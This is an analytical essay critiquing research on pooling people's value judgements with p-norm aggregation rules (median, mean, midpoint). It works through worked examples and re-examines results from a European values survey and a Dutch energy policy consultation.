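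For power, any pooled rating of the private car from 2 to 6 gives a total distance of 10, so with p = 1 the method does not determine whether the car is bad or good. Car sharing has the same range, because the friends rated it 1, 2, 6 and 7. A program could return 2 for the private car and 6 for car sharing, or the reverse, and either answer would satisfy the rule. The private car's pooled rating would have to be 6 if the friend who answered 7 had a weight of 1.01 instead of 1, or 2 if the friend who answered 1 had that extra weight instead.

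The mean is stable, but it is 4 for both options, a rating that none of the friends gave to either. This could mislead readers into thinking that the choice between driving and sharing makes no difference to power, when every friend sees a difference of at least four points. Because of such cases, Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend pooling interpretations only where people differ slightly. They warn that when people hold opposite views, the pooled judgement may be one that nobody holds.

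### Is the median utilitarian and the midpoint Rawlsian?

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the exponent an "ethical principle". Following earlier work by González-Pachón and Romero, they describe p = 1 as utilitarian, or Benthamite, because it minimises the total distance. They describe p = ∞ as egalitarian and link it to John Rawls, because it minimises the distance of the person furthest away. Choosing p would be a choice between moral theories, as these names suggest, only if distance from the pooled rating measured how badly off a person is.

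Utilitarians add up welfare, and people's welfare depends mostly on what the council does and how it affects them, not on whether the council's matrix resembles theirs. A resident who believes that street lighting attracts crime may disagree strongly with the pooled rating and still get home more safely because of the lights. Someone might mind that an official document misrepresents their idea of security, but this is a small part of anyone's welfare.

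Even if disagreement did make people worse off, p = 1 would maximise total welfare only if the harm grew in proportion to the distance. If a gap of 2 were four times as bad as a gap of 1, the utilitarian choice would be the mean. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define a person's utility with squared gaps, so maximising total utility in their model gives a weighted mean. Before squaring each gap, they divide it by one minus the priority that the person gives the value. The friend who drives badly gives safety a priority of 0.6, so his judgement gets four times as much weight as that of the friend who gives it 0.2. Pooling all four friends' judgements this way would give the car about 3.05 for safety. This weighting mixes what people think safety requires with how much they want it, although people who care more about safety may have thought harder about it, which is a reason to listen to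 them.

The Rawlsian label is even less apt. Rawls was concerned with the people who have the least of goods such as income and opportunity, but the person furthest from a pooled rating may be rich. A council could favour disadvantaged residents by giving them larger weights, but the weights have no effect at the setting labelled Rawlsian.

### Exaggerated answers

People who know the rule may not report what they believe. Suppose each friend wants the pooled rating of the car's safety to be as close as possible to his own. With p = 2, honest answers give a mean of 3.5. The friend who drives badly believes the answer is 3. If he reports 1 instead, the mean becomes (7 + 1 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 3.

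He could not gain this way if the group used the median. A person whose rating is below the median can shift it only by reporting something above it, which moves the result further from what he wants. According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), Duncan Black first showed in 1948 that the median has this property. The proof requires single-peaked preferences, where each person has one favourite result and likes others less the further they are from it on either side.

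Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, asked which other rules are safe from exaggeration. He considered rules that use only people's favourite results, treat everyone alike and never choose a result when another would suit everyone better. Of these, the safe ones are all medians of people's ballots and some fixed extra ballots. The extra ballots can break ties. If the friends agreed in advance to add one ballot at 4, the middle of the scale, the median for power would be 4, the median for safety would still be 3, and nobody could gain by exaggerating.

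There are other options besides the median. Measuring disagreement by distance implies that people mind a result one point too high as much as one that is one point too low. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) shows that some rules outside Moulin's family are also safe under this assumption. The mean is still unsafe, because the bad driver's false report works under the same assumption.

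In a large group, the midpoint is far easier to manipulate than the mean. Suppose a thousand residents' honest ratings of a measure run from −0.4 to +0.6, with a midpoint of 0.1. If one resident falsely reports −1, the midpoint falls to −0.2, but the mean falls by at most 0.0016.

A more serious problem for all these rules is that residents may care about the decision rather than the matrix. Ben, who opposes gun licensing, might want its pooled rating for security to be as low as possible, even though he honestly rates it −0.6. He would then report −1 under any rule, and a researcher who read his answer as a link judgement would be wrong about him. The median still limits the damage, because if it is at +0.2, a report of −1 affects it no more than a report of −0.6.

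### Minorities and extreme views

The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far people's judgements are from it. This is also the main complaint against it, since a large minority can be strongly opposed without affecting the result. The table shows three imaginary towns of 100 residents each.

| Ratings | Median | Mean | p = 3 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 at +0.5, 1 at −1 | +0.50 | +0.49 | +0.36 | −0.25 |
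| 60 at +0.5, 40 at −1 | +0.50 | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| 95 at +0.2, 4 at +1, 1 at −1 | +0.20 | +0.22 | +0.27 | 0 |

The median is the same in the first two towns, although one has a single dissenter and the other has forty. If eleven people in the second town changed sides, the median would change from +0.5 to −1. The midpoint has the opposite fault of giving one dissenter as much weight as forty, so it is also the same in both towns. It depends only on the two most extreme ratings, and the other 98 residents could change their answers to anything in between without affecting it.

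The third town shows that the midpoint does not reliably protect minorities either. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = ∞ for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, which matter greatly to a few people and may get little support from the rest. Suppose the table's third row contains ratings of ramps for fairness, and the four residents at +1 use wheelchairs. With p = ∞, one hostile neighbour's rating cancels out all four of theirs, and the pooled rating is lower than under any other rule in the table. Without his rating, the midpoint would be +0.6.

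The midpoint is hard to defend for surveys of individuals. In a sample of several thousand, somebody will probably choose each end of the scale for almost every question, so the midpoint will be 0 in almost every cell, whatever everyone else thinks. The midpoint makes more sense for a small number of units, such as countries, whose ratings are already averages. The median's fault matters less when most people agree and gets worse as the minority grows.

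Taking the mean can give a minority a proportional share in the rating without giving it a proportional share in decisions. The mean seems a fair compromise because each person moves it in proportion to the distance between their rating and the mean. If 70 residents rate a measure +0.5 and 30 rate it −0.5, the mean is +0.2. The minority has moved the rating three-tenths of the way from +0.5 to −0.5, but the measure still counts as promoting the value.

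In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study this effect in a related setting. The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked millions of people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Other researchers had proposed representing each participant as a list of weights on an outcome's features, averaging the lists, and letting the car choose the outcome with the higher score. These weights are closer to priorities than to link judgements, but the averaging is the same as with p = 2.

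Feffer and colleagues imagine a majority and a minority whose members each share one list of weights. They treat the lists as arrows and ask how often the minority gets its way when the two groups disagree. If the possible choices are spread evenly in all directions, the minority's share of disputed cases is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. A minority of 30 per cent whose arrow is at right angles to the majority's gets its way in about 26 per cent of disputed cases. If the angle between the groups is 150 degrees, it gets its way in only about 13 per cent. The minority thus has less influence than its size would suggest even when everyone is honest, and its influence shrinks as the disagreement grows.

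Strategic reporting makes this worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that brings the average back to its own true position. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever each group settles on one definite report that it has no reason to change, given the other's report, the majority wins every disputed case. No such pair of reports exists if the groups are nearly equal in size and almost directly opposed. In their model, taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when both groups report honestly.

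Picking one person at random and using that person's list for everyone does give the minority its exact share. A minority of 30 per cent has a 30 per cent chance of prevailing, and nobody gains by lying. Applied to link judgements, this rule would also avoid the problem with cameras, lighting and patrols, because the result would always be an interpretation that somebody holds. But few residents would accept one stranger's idea of security as the town's, and Feffer and colleagues note the standard objection that the rule leaves too much to chance. They conclude that better rules cannot replace discussion between the groups. Their deliberately simple model assumes that groups are uniform and choices are spread evenly, which is not true in practice, so the percentages should not be read as forecasts.

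### Choosing the exponent

Abia Alonso and colleagues offer guidelines for choosing p. They recommend p = 1 when people's value systems are similar, or when a participatory budget had a high and representative turnout. They consider p = ∞ best when views are widely dispersed or when minorities need special care. They say an intermediate p avoids the risk of ignoring either the majority or minorities, but that the right one is hard to find. They suggest an intermediate p for a budget vote in which poorer residents are under-represented.

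The last suggestion seems mistaken. A higher p gives more influence to people with unusual ratings, and poorer residents' ratings may not be unusual. Weighting the respondents would address the problem directly. If poorer residents are half of the population but only a fifth of the respondents, a weight of 2.5 for each of them and 0.625 for everyone else gives the two groups equal total weight. This works with the median as well as the mean.

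Abia Alonso and colleagues' advice on dispersed views is also hard to combine with their advice to pool only small differences. When ratings are close together, so are the median, the mean and the midpoint, and the choice of p hardly matters. It matters most when ratings are far apart, like the friends' ratings for power, but in those cases Abia Alonso and colleagues would have people reconcile their views before pooling them.

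Someone must still choose p, and in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri object that current methods leave this to the system's designer. They would ask participants how strongly they favour utilitarian over egalitarian decisions, derive a single p from the answers, and use it to pool the participants' ratings. This is more democratic, but pooling the answers about principles also requires a p. Trevorrow and Ajmeri pool those answers under many values of p and average the results, a method that the designer has again chosen. Participants would also need to understand that "egalitarian" here means favouring outlying opinions rather than, for instance, distributing hospital beds equally.

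Another way to choose a rule is to show people the results of different rules and ask which they prefer. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) did this with benefits rather than link judgements. Participants in the United States chose the "best compromise" from three health department proposals, each with different effects on three equally large groups. The effects were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. The study tested whether people would choose the proposal with the largest sum of benefits or the one with the largest Nash product, which is the groups' benefits multiplied together. For example, savings of $1, $101 and $101 have a larger sum than three savings of $51 (203 compared with 153), but a smaller product (10,201 compared with 132,651) because one group gets almost nothing.

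When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, most people chose the proposal with the largest product. Among participants who saw a bar chart of the benefits, 165 of 216 answers matched the product and 26 matched the sum, even though the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area on the chart. Without a chart, the figures were 116 and 37. Those answers are probably less reliable, because when the two rules agreed, only 56 of 132 answers without a chart picked the proposal they favoured. People also preferred the product to the Rawlsian rule of maximising the smallest benefit.

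These results suggest that people dislike both ignoring a group that gets almost nothing and caring only about that group, which gives some support to rules between the two extremes but doesn't identify a value of p. The Nash product multiplies benefits, and this depends on a natural zero point that link judgements, which can be negative, don't have. Applying it to the four friends would first require turning closeness into a benefit, for instance 7 minus each friend's distance from the pooled rating. The product is then largest at 3 for safety and 4 for power, so it agrees with the median on safety and settles the tie on power. If the benefit instead reaches zero at a distance of 5, the best rating for safety rises to about 3.3. Moore and colleagues did not test whether people would regard any of these numbers as a good compromise about what safety means.

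## What pooling produced in a European survey and a Dutch energy consultation

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried their pooling rules on answers from the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes, and from a Dutch municipality's consultation on energy policy. Neither asked people for link judgements, so the researchers inferred the links from other answers. Many of the results depend on how they made these inferences, and some depend on whom they included and how much weight they gave them.

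### Religion, divorce and parenthood in 34 countries

In the European example, the units are 34 countries. Lera-Leri and colleagues chose two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, divorce and parenthood by homosexual couples. They used three survey questions: how important religion is in the respondent's life, whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and whether divorce can be justified. They divided each country's respondents into religious and non-religious based on the first question.

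The researchers used religious respondents' answers about parenthood and divorce as each country's links for religiosity, and non-religious respondents' answers as its links for permissiveness. They describe this as "correlating" the answers, but the figures look like each group's average answer, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. They also used the share of people who find religion important as the country's priority for religiosity over permissiveness. The table shows five of the 34 countries.

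| Country | Religion important | Religiosity: parenthood | Religiosity: divorce | Permissiveness: parenthood | Permissiveness: divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 40% | +0.54 | +0.41 | +0.70 | +0.71 |
| Germany | 36% | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.42 | +0.59 |
| Estonia | 26% | −0.52 | −0.07 | −0.23 | +0.24 |
| Poland | 80% | −0.49 | −0.17 | −0.20 | +0.34 |
| Azerbaijan | 60% | −0.83 | −0.32 | −0.85 | −0.13 |

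It is doubtful that these figures, which measure attitudes, are also link judgements. Religious Icelanders mostly accept divorce, but this doesn't mean they think divorce promotes religiosity. They may think faith has nothing to do with it, or accept divorce in spite of their faith. In fact, religious Icelanders accept divorce less (+0.41) than non-religious ones do (+0.71). The same pattern holds for divorce in all 34 countries, and for parenthood in every country except Azerbaijan, where the two groups hardly differ. If these answers are evidence of what religiosity requires, they suggest that it counts somewhat against both actions, even where the recorded link is positive.

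The links for permissiveness are harder still to defend, because none of the three questions is about permissiveness. The researchers assume that people who don't find religion important value permissiveness instead. They considered secularism as the opposite of religiosity but preferred permissiveness because it relates specifically to sexual freedom. If permissiveness means sexual freedom, Azerbaijan's −0.85 implies that parenthood by homosexual couples strongly demotes it, which hardly anyone believes. A better explanation is that many non-religious Azerbaijanis aren't permissive. Estonia's priorities have the same problem. The method gives permissiveness a priority of 0.74 there because 74 per cent of Estonians don't find religion important, but non-religious Estonians on average doubt that homosexual couples are equally good parents.

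Lera-Leri and colleagues say that they don't aim to provide realistic insights about European values, and that the study only illustrates their method with a simplified example. The objections above therefore don't count against the pooling rules, but nobody should cite the results as evidence of what Europeans think religiosity requires.

### Countries or people

The example is more useful for showing how much the result depends on the weights. The researchers pooled the countries twice, first weighting them equally and then by population. The table shows the results from their 2024 paper.

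| Weights and exponent | Religiosity: parenthood | Religiosity: divorce | Permissiveness: parenthood | Permissiveness: divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, p = 1 | −0.288 | +0.013 | −0.054 | +0.318 |
| Equal, p = 2 | −0.224 | +0.031 | −0.032 | +0.315 |
| Population, p = 1 | +0.007 | +0.123 | +0.187 | +0.503 |
| Population, p = 2 | −0.128 | +0.111 | +0.059 | +0.400 |
| Either, p = ∞ | −0.148 | +0.027 | −0.077 | +0.159 |

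With p = 1, the pooled link between religiosity and parenthood by homosexual couples is −0.288 with equal weights and +0.007 with population weights, so its sign depends on the weights. The unweighted median is negative because 21 of the 34 countries have a negative rating for this link. Population weights give more influence to Germany, France and Great Britain, whose ratings are positive, but also to Russia, the most populous country in the survey, whose rating is −0.59.

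Lera-Leri and colleagues describe the weighted result as showing that such parenthood promotes religiosity. The weights raise the median by almost 0.3, but only to 0.007, which is practically zero, and the positive sign is fragile. The figure is probably Switzerland's own rating, which the country table rounds to 0.01, and the next country down is Czechia at −0.09. Somewhat more weight on the countries below Switzerland would make the result negative again. It is also negative if the mean is used instead of the median, at −0.128.

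The unweighted figure of −0.288 is less exact than it looks. The two middle countries are Croatia at −0.41 and Hungary at −0.27, and every number between them has the same total distance from the 34 ratings, so the researchers' program could have returned any of them.

This kind of tie affects the conclusion about priorities. Religion is important to most people in 17 of the countries and to a minority in the other 17. The two middle countries are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, so any pooled priority between those figures fits equally well with p = 1. The program returned 0.504, and Lera-Leri and colleagues conclude that religiosity comes slightly ahead of permissiveness. A value of 0.49 would fit just as well and would put permissiveness ahead. With population weights, permissiveness comes first with p = 1 and p = 2, and religiosity with p = 3.

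Whether countries should count equally depends on what the result is for. Equal weights make sense for a body in which each state has one vote, but less sense for a claim about Europeans, because they give one Icelander about as much influence as 400 Russians. Population weights are better for such a claim, but they don't make the median of the countries the view of the median European. For example, the average answer of religious Hungarians about divorce is 0.00, which could come from an even split.

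Population weights are also wrong for the religiosity cells, because they are based on each country's whole population and the cells contain only religious people's answers. Germany, with about 84 million people, gets more than twice the weight of Poland, with about 38 million. But if the survey's shares hold for the whole population, each country has about 30 million people who find religion important. To describe religious Europeans, researchers should give the two countries nearly equal weight in these cells, and Poland's −0.49 would then count for much more against Germany's +0.20.

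The pooled result also depends on which countries are included. The 34 include Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia, which some lists of European countries leave out. Without these three, the unweighted median for religiosity and parenthood would change modestly, to Slovenia's −0.22. The midpoint, which is the pooled link at p = ∞, is more sensitive. For permissiveness and parenthood, it would change sign, from −0.077 to +0.06, because Azerbaijan's −0.85 would no longer be the lowest rating.

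### Why the two papers report different midpoints

For permissiveness and divorce at p = ∞, Lera-Leri and colleagues reported 0.234 in their 2022 paper and 0.159 in their 2024 paper. A change in the data is unlikely to be the reason, because the later paper prints figures for twelve of the countries and they match the earlier ones. Neither paper explains the difference, but one can infer an explanation from the published country ratings.

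At p = ∞, only the largest gap between any country's rating and the pooled one matters. The widest disagreement is about permissiveness and parenthood, where the ratings run from Azerbaijan's −0.85 to Iceland's +0.70. Placing the pooled rating halfway, at about −0.08, leaves a gap of 0.775 to each, and any other value would be further from one of them. Both papers report a pooled rating of −0.077.

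The other three cells can take any value that leaves no gap larger than 0.775. For permissiveness and divorce, the extremes are Armenia at −0.45 and Sweden at +0.76, so the pooled rating can be as low as 0.76 − 0.775, or about −0.02, and as high as −0.45 + 0.775, or about 0.33. Both published figures lie in this range, so they are equally good by the rule's standard. The two programs probably stopped at different points.

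The same calculation gives a range of about −0.22 to +0.28 for religiosity and divorce. The rule therefore doesn't even determine whether this link is positive or negative, although the 2024 paper reports it as 0.027. Anyone who publishes a result at p = ∞ should say how they chose among the equally good answers, such as by taking the midpoint in every cell.

These ranges also create a problem for Lera-Leri and colleagues' suggestion that decision-makers find the exponent whose result is equally far from the results at p = 1 and p = ∞. Exponents below this balance point count as leaning towards the majority, and those above it as leaning towards people with unusual views. The balance point was between 2 and 3 in the European data and near 3 in the Dutch data. But if the result at p = ∞ could be anywhere in a range, the balance point depends on where in that range the program stopped.

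### Reasons for six energy policies

The Dutch data are closer to link judgements because people explained their choices. In the consultation described earlier, held in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân in April and May 2020, residents divided 100 points among six energy policies that policymakers had developed with a panel of 45 citizens. Four annotators identified 18 values in the residents' 3,229 written reasons. Liscio and colleagues kept the five that appeared at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

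Their best method corrects the shared starting matrix in two steps. The first step compares a person's reasons with each other. Suppose a resident supports a plan led by the municipality because of leadership and a plan led by residents because of self-determination. The method deletes the links between self-determination and the municipality's plan and between leadership and the residents' plan, because she mentioned each value for only one plan.

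The second step is the correction described earlier, which deletes links to unmentioned values that rank above those mentioned in a reason. The points determine this ranking and affect the links only through it.

Lera-Leri and colleagues pooled matrices for 795 people, giving each person the same weight. Every entry is 0 or 1, so the mean in each cell is the share of people with that link. The table shows these means and the average number of points each policy received.

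| Policy | Points | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | 0.116 | 0.065 | 0.452 | 0.110 | 0.048 |
| Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | 0.116 | 0.039 | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.396 |
| The market decides | 9.39 | 0.134 | 0.015 | 0.055 | 0.048 | 0.012 |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | 0.117 | 0.349 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
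| Focus on energy storage | 12.96 | 0.121 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.028 |
| Become a major energy supplier | 4.71 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.022 |

The highest mean is 0.452, for the link between leadership and the municipality's plan. Fewer than half of the people made any one link, so with p = 1 the pooled rating is 0 in all 30 cells. Taken literally, this majority result means that none of the five values is relevant to any of the six policies.

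At p = ∞, every cell is 0.5, because for each link at least one person has a 1 and at least one has a 0. Annotators found leadership in 349 reasons for the municipality's plan and in three for becoming a major energy supplier, yet both links get the same pooled rating. All five values also tie for third place in the pooled priorities.

An exponent between these extremes doesn't help much. With ratings of only 0 and 1, any finite p above 1 ranks the links in the same order as the mean, and raising p beyond 2 moves all the pooled values closer to 0.5. With p = 3, the highest link would be about 0.48 and the lowest about 0.06. These values would be harder to interpret than percentages and would contain no extra information.

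### What the municipality could use

The municipality could not choose a policy with either the majority result or the midpoint. Whether every cell is 0 or 0.5, all six policies have the same score, whatever priorities residents have.

The means give the policies different scores, but with equal priorities for the five values, these scores rank the policies in almost the same order as the points people gave them. Only the market and storage change places. This is partly because people could give reasons only for policies they had given points to. A popular policy therefore tends to collect more links to every value, and using those links to justify choosing it would count its popularity twice.

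A policy's popularity also distorts comparisons within a single value. Supporters of becoming a major energy supplier seem to have cared more about cost than supporters of the municipality's plan did. Cost-effectiveness accounts for 58 of the 155 times (37 per cent) annotators found one of the five values in reasons for the supplier policy, compared with 90 of 604 (15 per cent) for the municipality's plan. Yet cost-effectiveness has a higher mean for the municipality's plan (0.116) than for the supplier policy (0.075), because the plan had more supporters.

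The means still usefully summarise why people supported each policy. The 0.349 for nature and large-scale generation is probably the most informative figure. It suggests that many supporters wanted to concentrate energy production in a few places to protect the rest of the Frisian landscape, and the municipality could consider this when choosing sites. The two higher figures are less surprising, because the annotators' description of leadership refers to a person or organisation taking charge, which is almost what "the municipality takes the lead" means, and "residents do it themselves" is close to a definition of self-determination.

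### Silence and opposition

Officially, a 0 means that the value is not relevant to the policy for that person, but it could also mean that the person never mentioned the value. The published numbers suggest that most of the zeros arose because people didn't mention the value, so they don't necessarily show that most residents see no link between these values and the policies.

Liscio and colleagues report that their corrections reduced the number of ones in a matrix from 21 to 15.71 on average, out of 30 cells. But the 30 means in the pooled matrix add up to only about 2.8, so the average person in the pool had fewer than three links. The pooled figures instead closely match how often people mentioned each value. For leadership and the municipality's plan, the pooled mean of 0.452 corresponds to about 359 of the 795 people, and annotators counted 349 mentions. For nature and large-scale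 generation, the mean corresponds to about 277 people, and annotators counted 269 mentions. Lera-Leri and colleagues also say that a one in the data means somebody mentioned the value to justify the policy.

The most likely explanation is that the pooled matrices contain a 1 roughly where a person's reasons mentioned the value and a 0 everywhere else. Neither paper says this, and it doesn't account for the small differences between the two sets of numbers. If this is right, the researchers recorded no link whenever a person didn't mention the value.

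The majority result depends on this choice. If the 795 matrices had contained an average of 15.71 ones, more than half of all their entries would have been ones. At least one cell would then have had a majority of ones, so pooling with p = 1 could not have returned 0 in every cell.

A fairer method would leave an entry blank when a person gave no reason for the policy, and pool only the reasons people gave. This could change the result for leadership. If fewer than 698 people gave a reason for the municipality's plan, the 349 mentions would come from a majority of them.

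The matrix has no entry for demotion, so a resident who thinks large-scale generation would ruin the landscape gets a 0 for nature, the same as one who never considered the landscape. The mean of 0.349 could therefore hide a serious dispute. If the other 65 per cent were indifferent, the municipality could treat protecting the landscape as a point in the policy's favour. If half of them thought the policy would damage the landscape, about a third of the pool would be on each side. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that annotators recorded values only where they supported a choice, and they suggest also recording when a choice demotes a value. To do that here, the consultation would need to ask people why they gave a policy no points.

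### Who took part

Even perfectly accurate links would describe only the people whose judgements were pooled. In Súdwest-Fryslân, the pooled result uses matrices for 795 of the 1,376 participants, or 58 per cent. People who disliked writing, or who thought their reasons were obvious, probably had less influence on the links than on the points.

The participants may also be a small part of the population. Suppose Paris had asked the 6.5 per cent of residents who voted on its 2023 participatory budget whether a project promotes fairness, and 80 per cent of them had said yes. The share of all residents who agreed could be anywhere from 5.2 per cent, if no non-voters agreed, to 98.7 per cent, if all of them did. Without some assumption about non-voters, the answers would reveal almost nothing about what most Parisians think.

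Weighting the answers corrects the balance between rich and poor, but it usually assumes that non-voters resemble voters of the same age, income or district. It fails if the poorer residents who vote differ from those who don't, for example because they belong to organisations that campaign for the projects or know more about them.

Abia Alonso and colleagues support using an estimate of the whole population's values alongside the votes. They cite earlier work by Serramia and others, who used real data to find budgets that compromise between the two and reported that these satisfied both participants and non-participants well. An estimate based on voters' comments will have the same bias as the votes. A random sample would be much better, even a far smaller one. With 1,000 randomly chosen residents, the margin of error for a percentage is about three points, provided that nearly everyone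 invited takes part. A city could also ask these residents directly whether each project promotes or demotes each value, which neither the European survey nor the Dutch consultation did.

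## Several interpretations kept side by side

When a town's residents hold opposite views, a single pooled interpretation misrepresents them, even with better surveys. Suppose half the residents share Ana's rating of gun licensing for security (+0.8) and the other half share Ben's (−0.6). The mean is +0.1, which implies that licensing makes almost no difference to security. Nobody believes this, and every resident's own rating is 0.7 away from the mean. The council can describe the whole town accurately by keeping two interpretations, one for each half.

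Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that researchers need several pooled results when people cluster around different views, because a single result might not represent anybody. They also think people should consent to the process and have explicit ways to dispute its results. They imagine a woman, Amber, whose estimated value system differs noticeably from society's. Software acting for her would check whether the researchers had overlooked a value she cares about or misread her behaviour. If so, her complaint would be used to correct the data. Otherwise, she simply disagrees, and it would be wrong to list her as a party to the agreement.

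This right to refuse has very little effect on other people, because nobody else has to change a rating if Ben won't have +0.1 recorded as his view.

### How the groups form

Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest clustering similar interpretations first and then pooling within each cluster. Ordinary clustering methods usually put everyone in some cluster, even if it fits them badly. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues therefore give each person two tolerances, one for how far a group's value-action matrix may be from the person's own and one for how far its priorities may be. They measure distance with the earlier formula, setting the exponent p to 2.

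The method first links two people if the distance between their matrices and the distance between their priorities are both below the smaller of their two tolerances. Someone with a very low tolerance may therefore have no links and form a group of one.

Everyone then adjusts a working copy of their ratings in repeated rounds. For one action and one value, person i's working rating z changes as follows:

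zᵢ(t+1) = zᵢ(t) + ε Σⱼ (zⱼ(t) − zᵢ(t)) + 2α(t) (xᵢ − zᵢ(t)) / (1 − ωᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the person's original rating, ωᵢ is the priority they give the value, and the sum runs over the people they are currently linked to. The term with ε moves the person's rating a small part of the way towards these neighbours' ratings. The term with α pulls it back towards the original rating, more strongly if the value is a high priority for them. If the result falls outside the scale, the method moves it to the nearest permitted rating. Priorities go through similar rounds.

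The pull α(t) shrinks over time, which allows people who stay connected to end up at the same rating. It shrinks slowly enough, however, to determine what that rating is. After each round the method also redraws the links, using the working ratings. When the ratings stop changing, each set of people who are connected, directly or through others, forms a group. The group's rating is

y = Σᵢ xᵢ / (1 − ωᵢ)² ÷ Σᵢ 1 / (1 − ωᵢ)²

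which is a mean weighted by priorities.

Links depend on priorities as well as ratings, so two people with identical matrices can end up in different groups. The eight groups may therefore represent fewer than eight interpretations of the values.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also value the method because it doesn't need a central office to collect everyone's matrix, which could protect privacy in areas such as medical decisions. Their tests don't demonstrate this advantage, because every participant could compare ratings with every other participant.

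### Agreements beyond a member's tolerance

The method is supposed to find agreements that every member can accept, but it doesn't guarantee them. It compares neighbours' working ratings, and never compares the group's final matrix with each member's original one. Someone can therefore be linked through a chain of neighbours to a group whose result is outside their tolerance.

This can happen even to the four friends in the researchers' example. One of them, a car enthusiast, rates the private car 7 for power, tradition and safety, and car sharing 1 for all three. His matrix is 8.1 away from that of the friend who drives badly, and 11.9 and 14.7 away from the other two. Suppose everyone's tolerance is 8.2 for ratings and 0.5 for priorities, which is high enough that priorities don't exclude anyone. The car enthusiast is then linked only to the bad driver, who is also linked to the other two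 friends. If the pull back towards the original ratings is weak from the start, no links break and all four friends form one group.

The group rates car sharing above the private car for all three values, by 4.3 to 3.7 for power, 4.5 to 3.5 for tradition and 4.6 to 3.1 for safety. The group's matrix is 8.6 away from the car enthusiast's, which exceeds his tolerance, and it reverses every comparison he made.

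A final check would solve the problem by comparing each group's matrix with its members' original ones, removing anyone for whom the difference exceeds their tolerance, and recalculating. Without the car enthusiast, the other three would get a matrix no more than 5.3 away from any of theirs.

A result within everyone's tolerance may still lead to a decision that some members oppose. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say their tolerances implement a principle from Abia Alonso and colleagues that decisions based on a pooled value system should differ as little as possible from those based on each person's own. But a small distance between matrices doesn't guarantee the same decision. If one resident rates patrols 0.51 and lighting 0.50, and another rates patrols 0.50 and lighting 0.51, they would choose different measures.

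### How many groups the method found

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 participants in the Dutch energy consultation and to the European survey. Nobody had asked the participants how much disagreement they would tolerate, so the researchers calculated the distance between every pair of people or countries and used the quartiles of these distances as tolerances for everyone.

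| Tolerance | Dutch groups | European groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not tested |

With the lowest tolerance, the Dutch participants formed one large group and many much smaller ones, often with only one person. The researchers preferred the eight groups at the median distance, which fitted people nearly as well and were easier to interpret. They then ranked the six energy policies for each group using TOPSIS, a standard method that favours options close to an imaginary best option and far from an imaginary worst one. The table shows each group's first and last choices.

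| Group | First choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Residents do it themselves | Large-scale generation |
| 2 | The market decides | Municipality, residents (tied) |
| 3 | Major energy supplier | Municipality, residents, market, large-scale generation (tied) |
| 4 | Municipality, large-scale generation, storage, supplier (tied) | Residents do it themselves |
| 5 | Municipality, residents (tied) | The market decides |
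| 6 | Large-scale generation, storage (tied) | Major energy supplier |
| 7 | The market decides | Municipality, large-scale generation, storage (tied) |
| 8 | Major energy supplier | Residents do it themselves |

The groups differ, but the list is hard to use without their sizes, which the researchers don't report. Four of the eight groups have either the market or the supplier policy as their sole first choice. Yet according to Lera-Leri and colleagues (2024), participants gave these two policies only about 14 of their 100 points on average. Either the four groups are small, or the rankings don't reflect what their members want. A municipality that treated the eight groups as equal in size could badly overestimate support for leaving energy to the market.

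The results are also hard to compare with the earlier pooling of the Dutch data, because the matrices seem to differ. In the 2024 paper, every pooled link at p = ∞ was 0.5. If that were still true, nobody's utility, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define it, could be higher than about −11.7, but they report utilities of up to −8 for the same rule. Adding more people to the old matrices would not explain this, because the people who had disagreed about a link would still disagree.

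### Which European group is more favourable

With the median tolerance, the European countries split into two groups. One consists mainly of Eastern European countries, with Italy and Portugal, and gives religiosity the higher priority. The other is mostly Western European and puts permissiveness first. The method produced these two matrices:

| | Religiosity: parenthood | Religiosity: divorce | Permissiveness: parenthood | Permissiveness: divorce |
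|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ratings | −0.62 | −0.37 | −0.38 | +0.15 |
| Higher ratings | +0.11 | +0.23 | +0.32 | +0.54 |

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues write that the group more aligned with religiosity rates both parenthood by homosexual couples and divorce higher. This is almost certainly a labelling mistake. In the country ratings that Lera-Leri and colleagues published in 2022, religion is important to most people in 17 countries, and all of these except Portugal have a negative rating for parenthood by homosexual couples with respect to religiosity. The highest ratings for both actions come from countries such as Iceland and Sweden, where most people don't find religion important.

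The published formula also helps check which matrix belongs to which group. If the first group consists of the 17 mostly religious countries and Lithuania, its weighted means are −0.61 and −0.35 for religiosity, and −0.38 and +0.15 for permissiveness, which almost exactly match the lower ratings. The plain means of the other 16 countries for religiosity are +0.10 and +0.24, close to the higher ratings. The data therefore support the conclusion that the more religious group is less favourable to both actions, which is the opposite of what the paper says.

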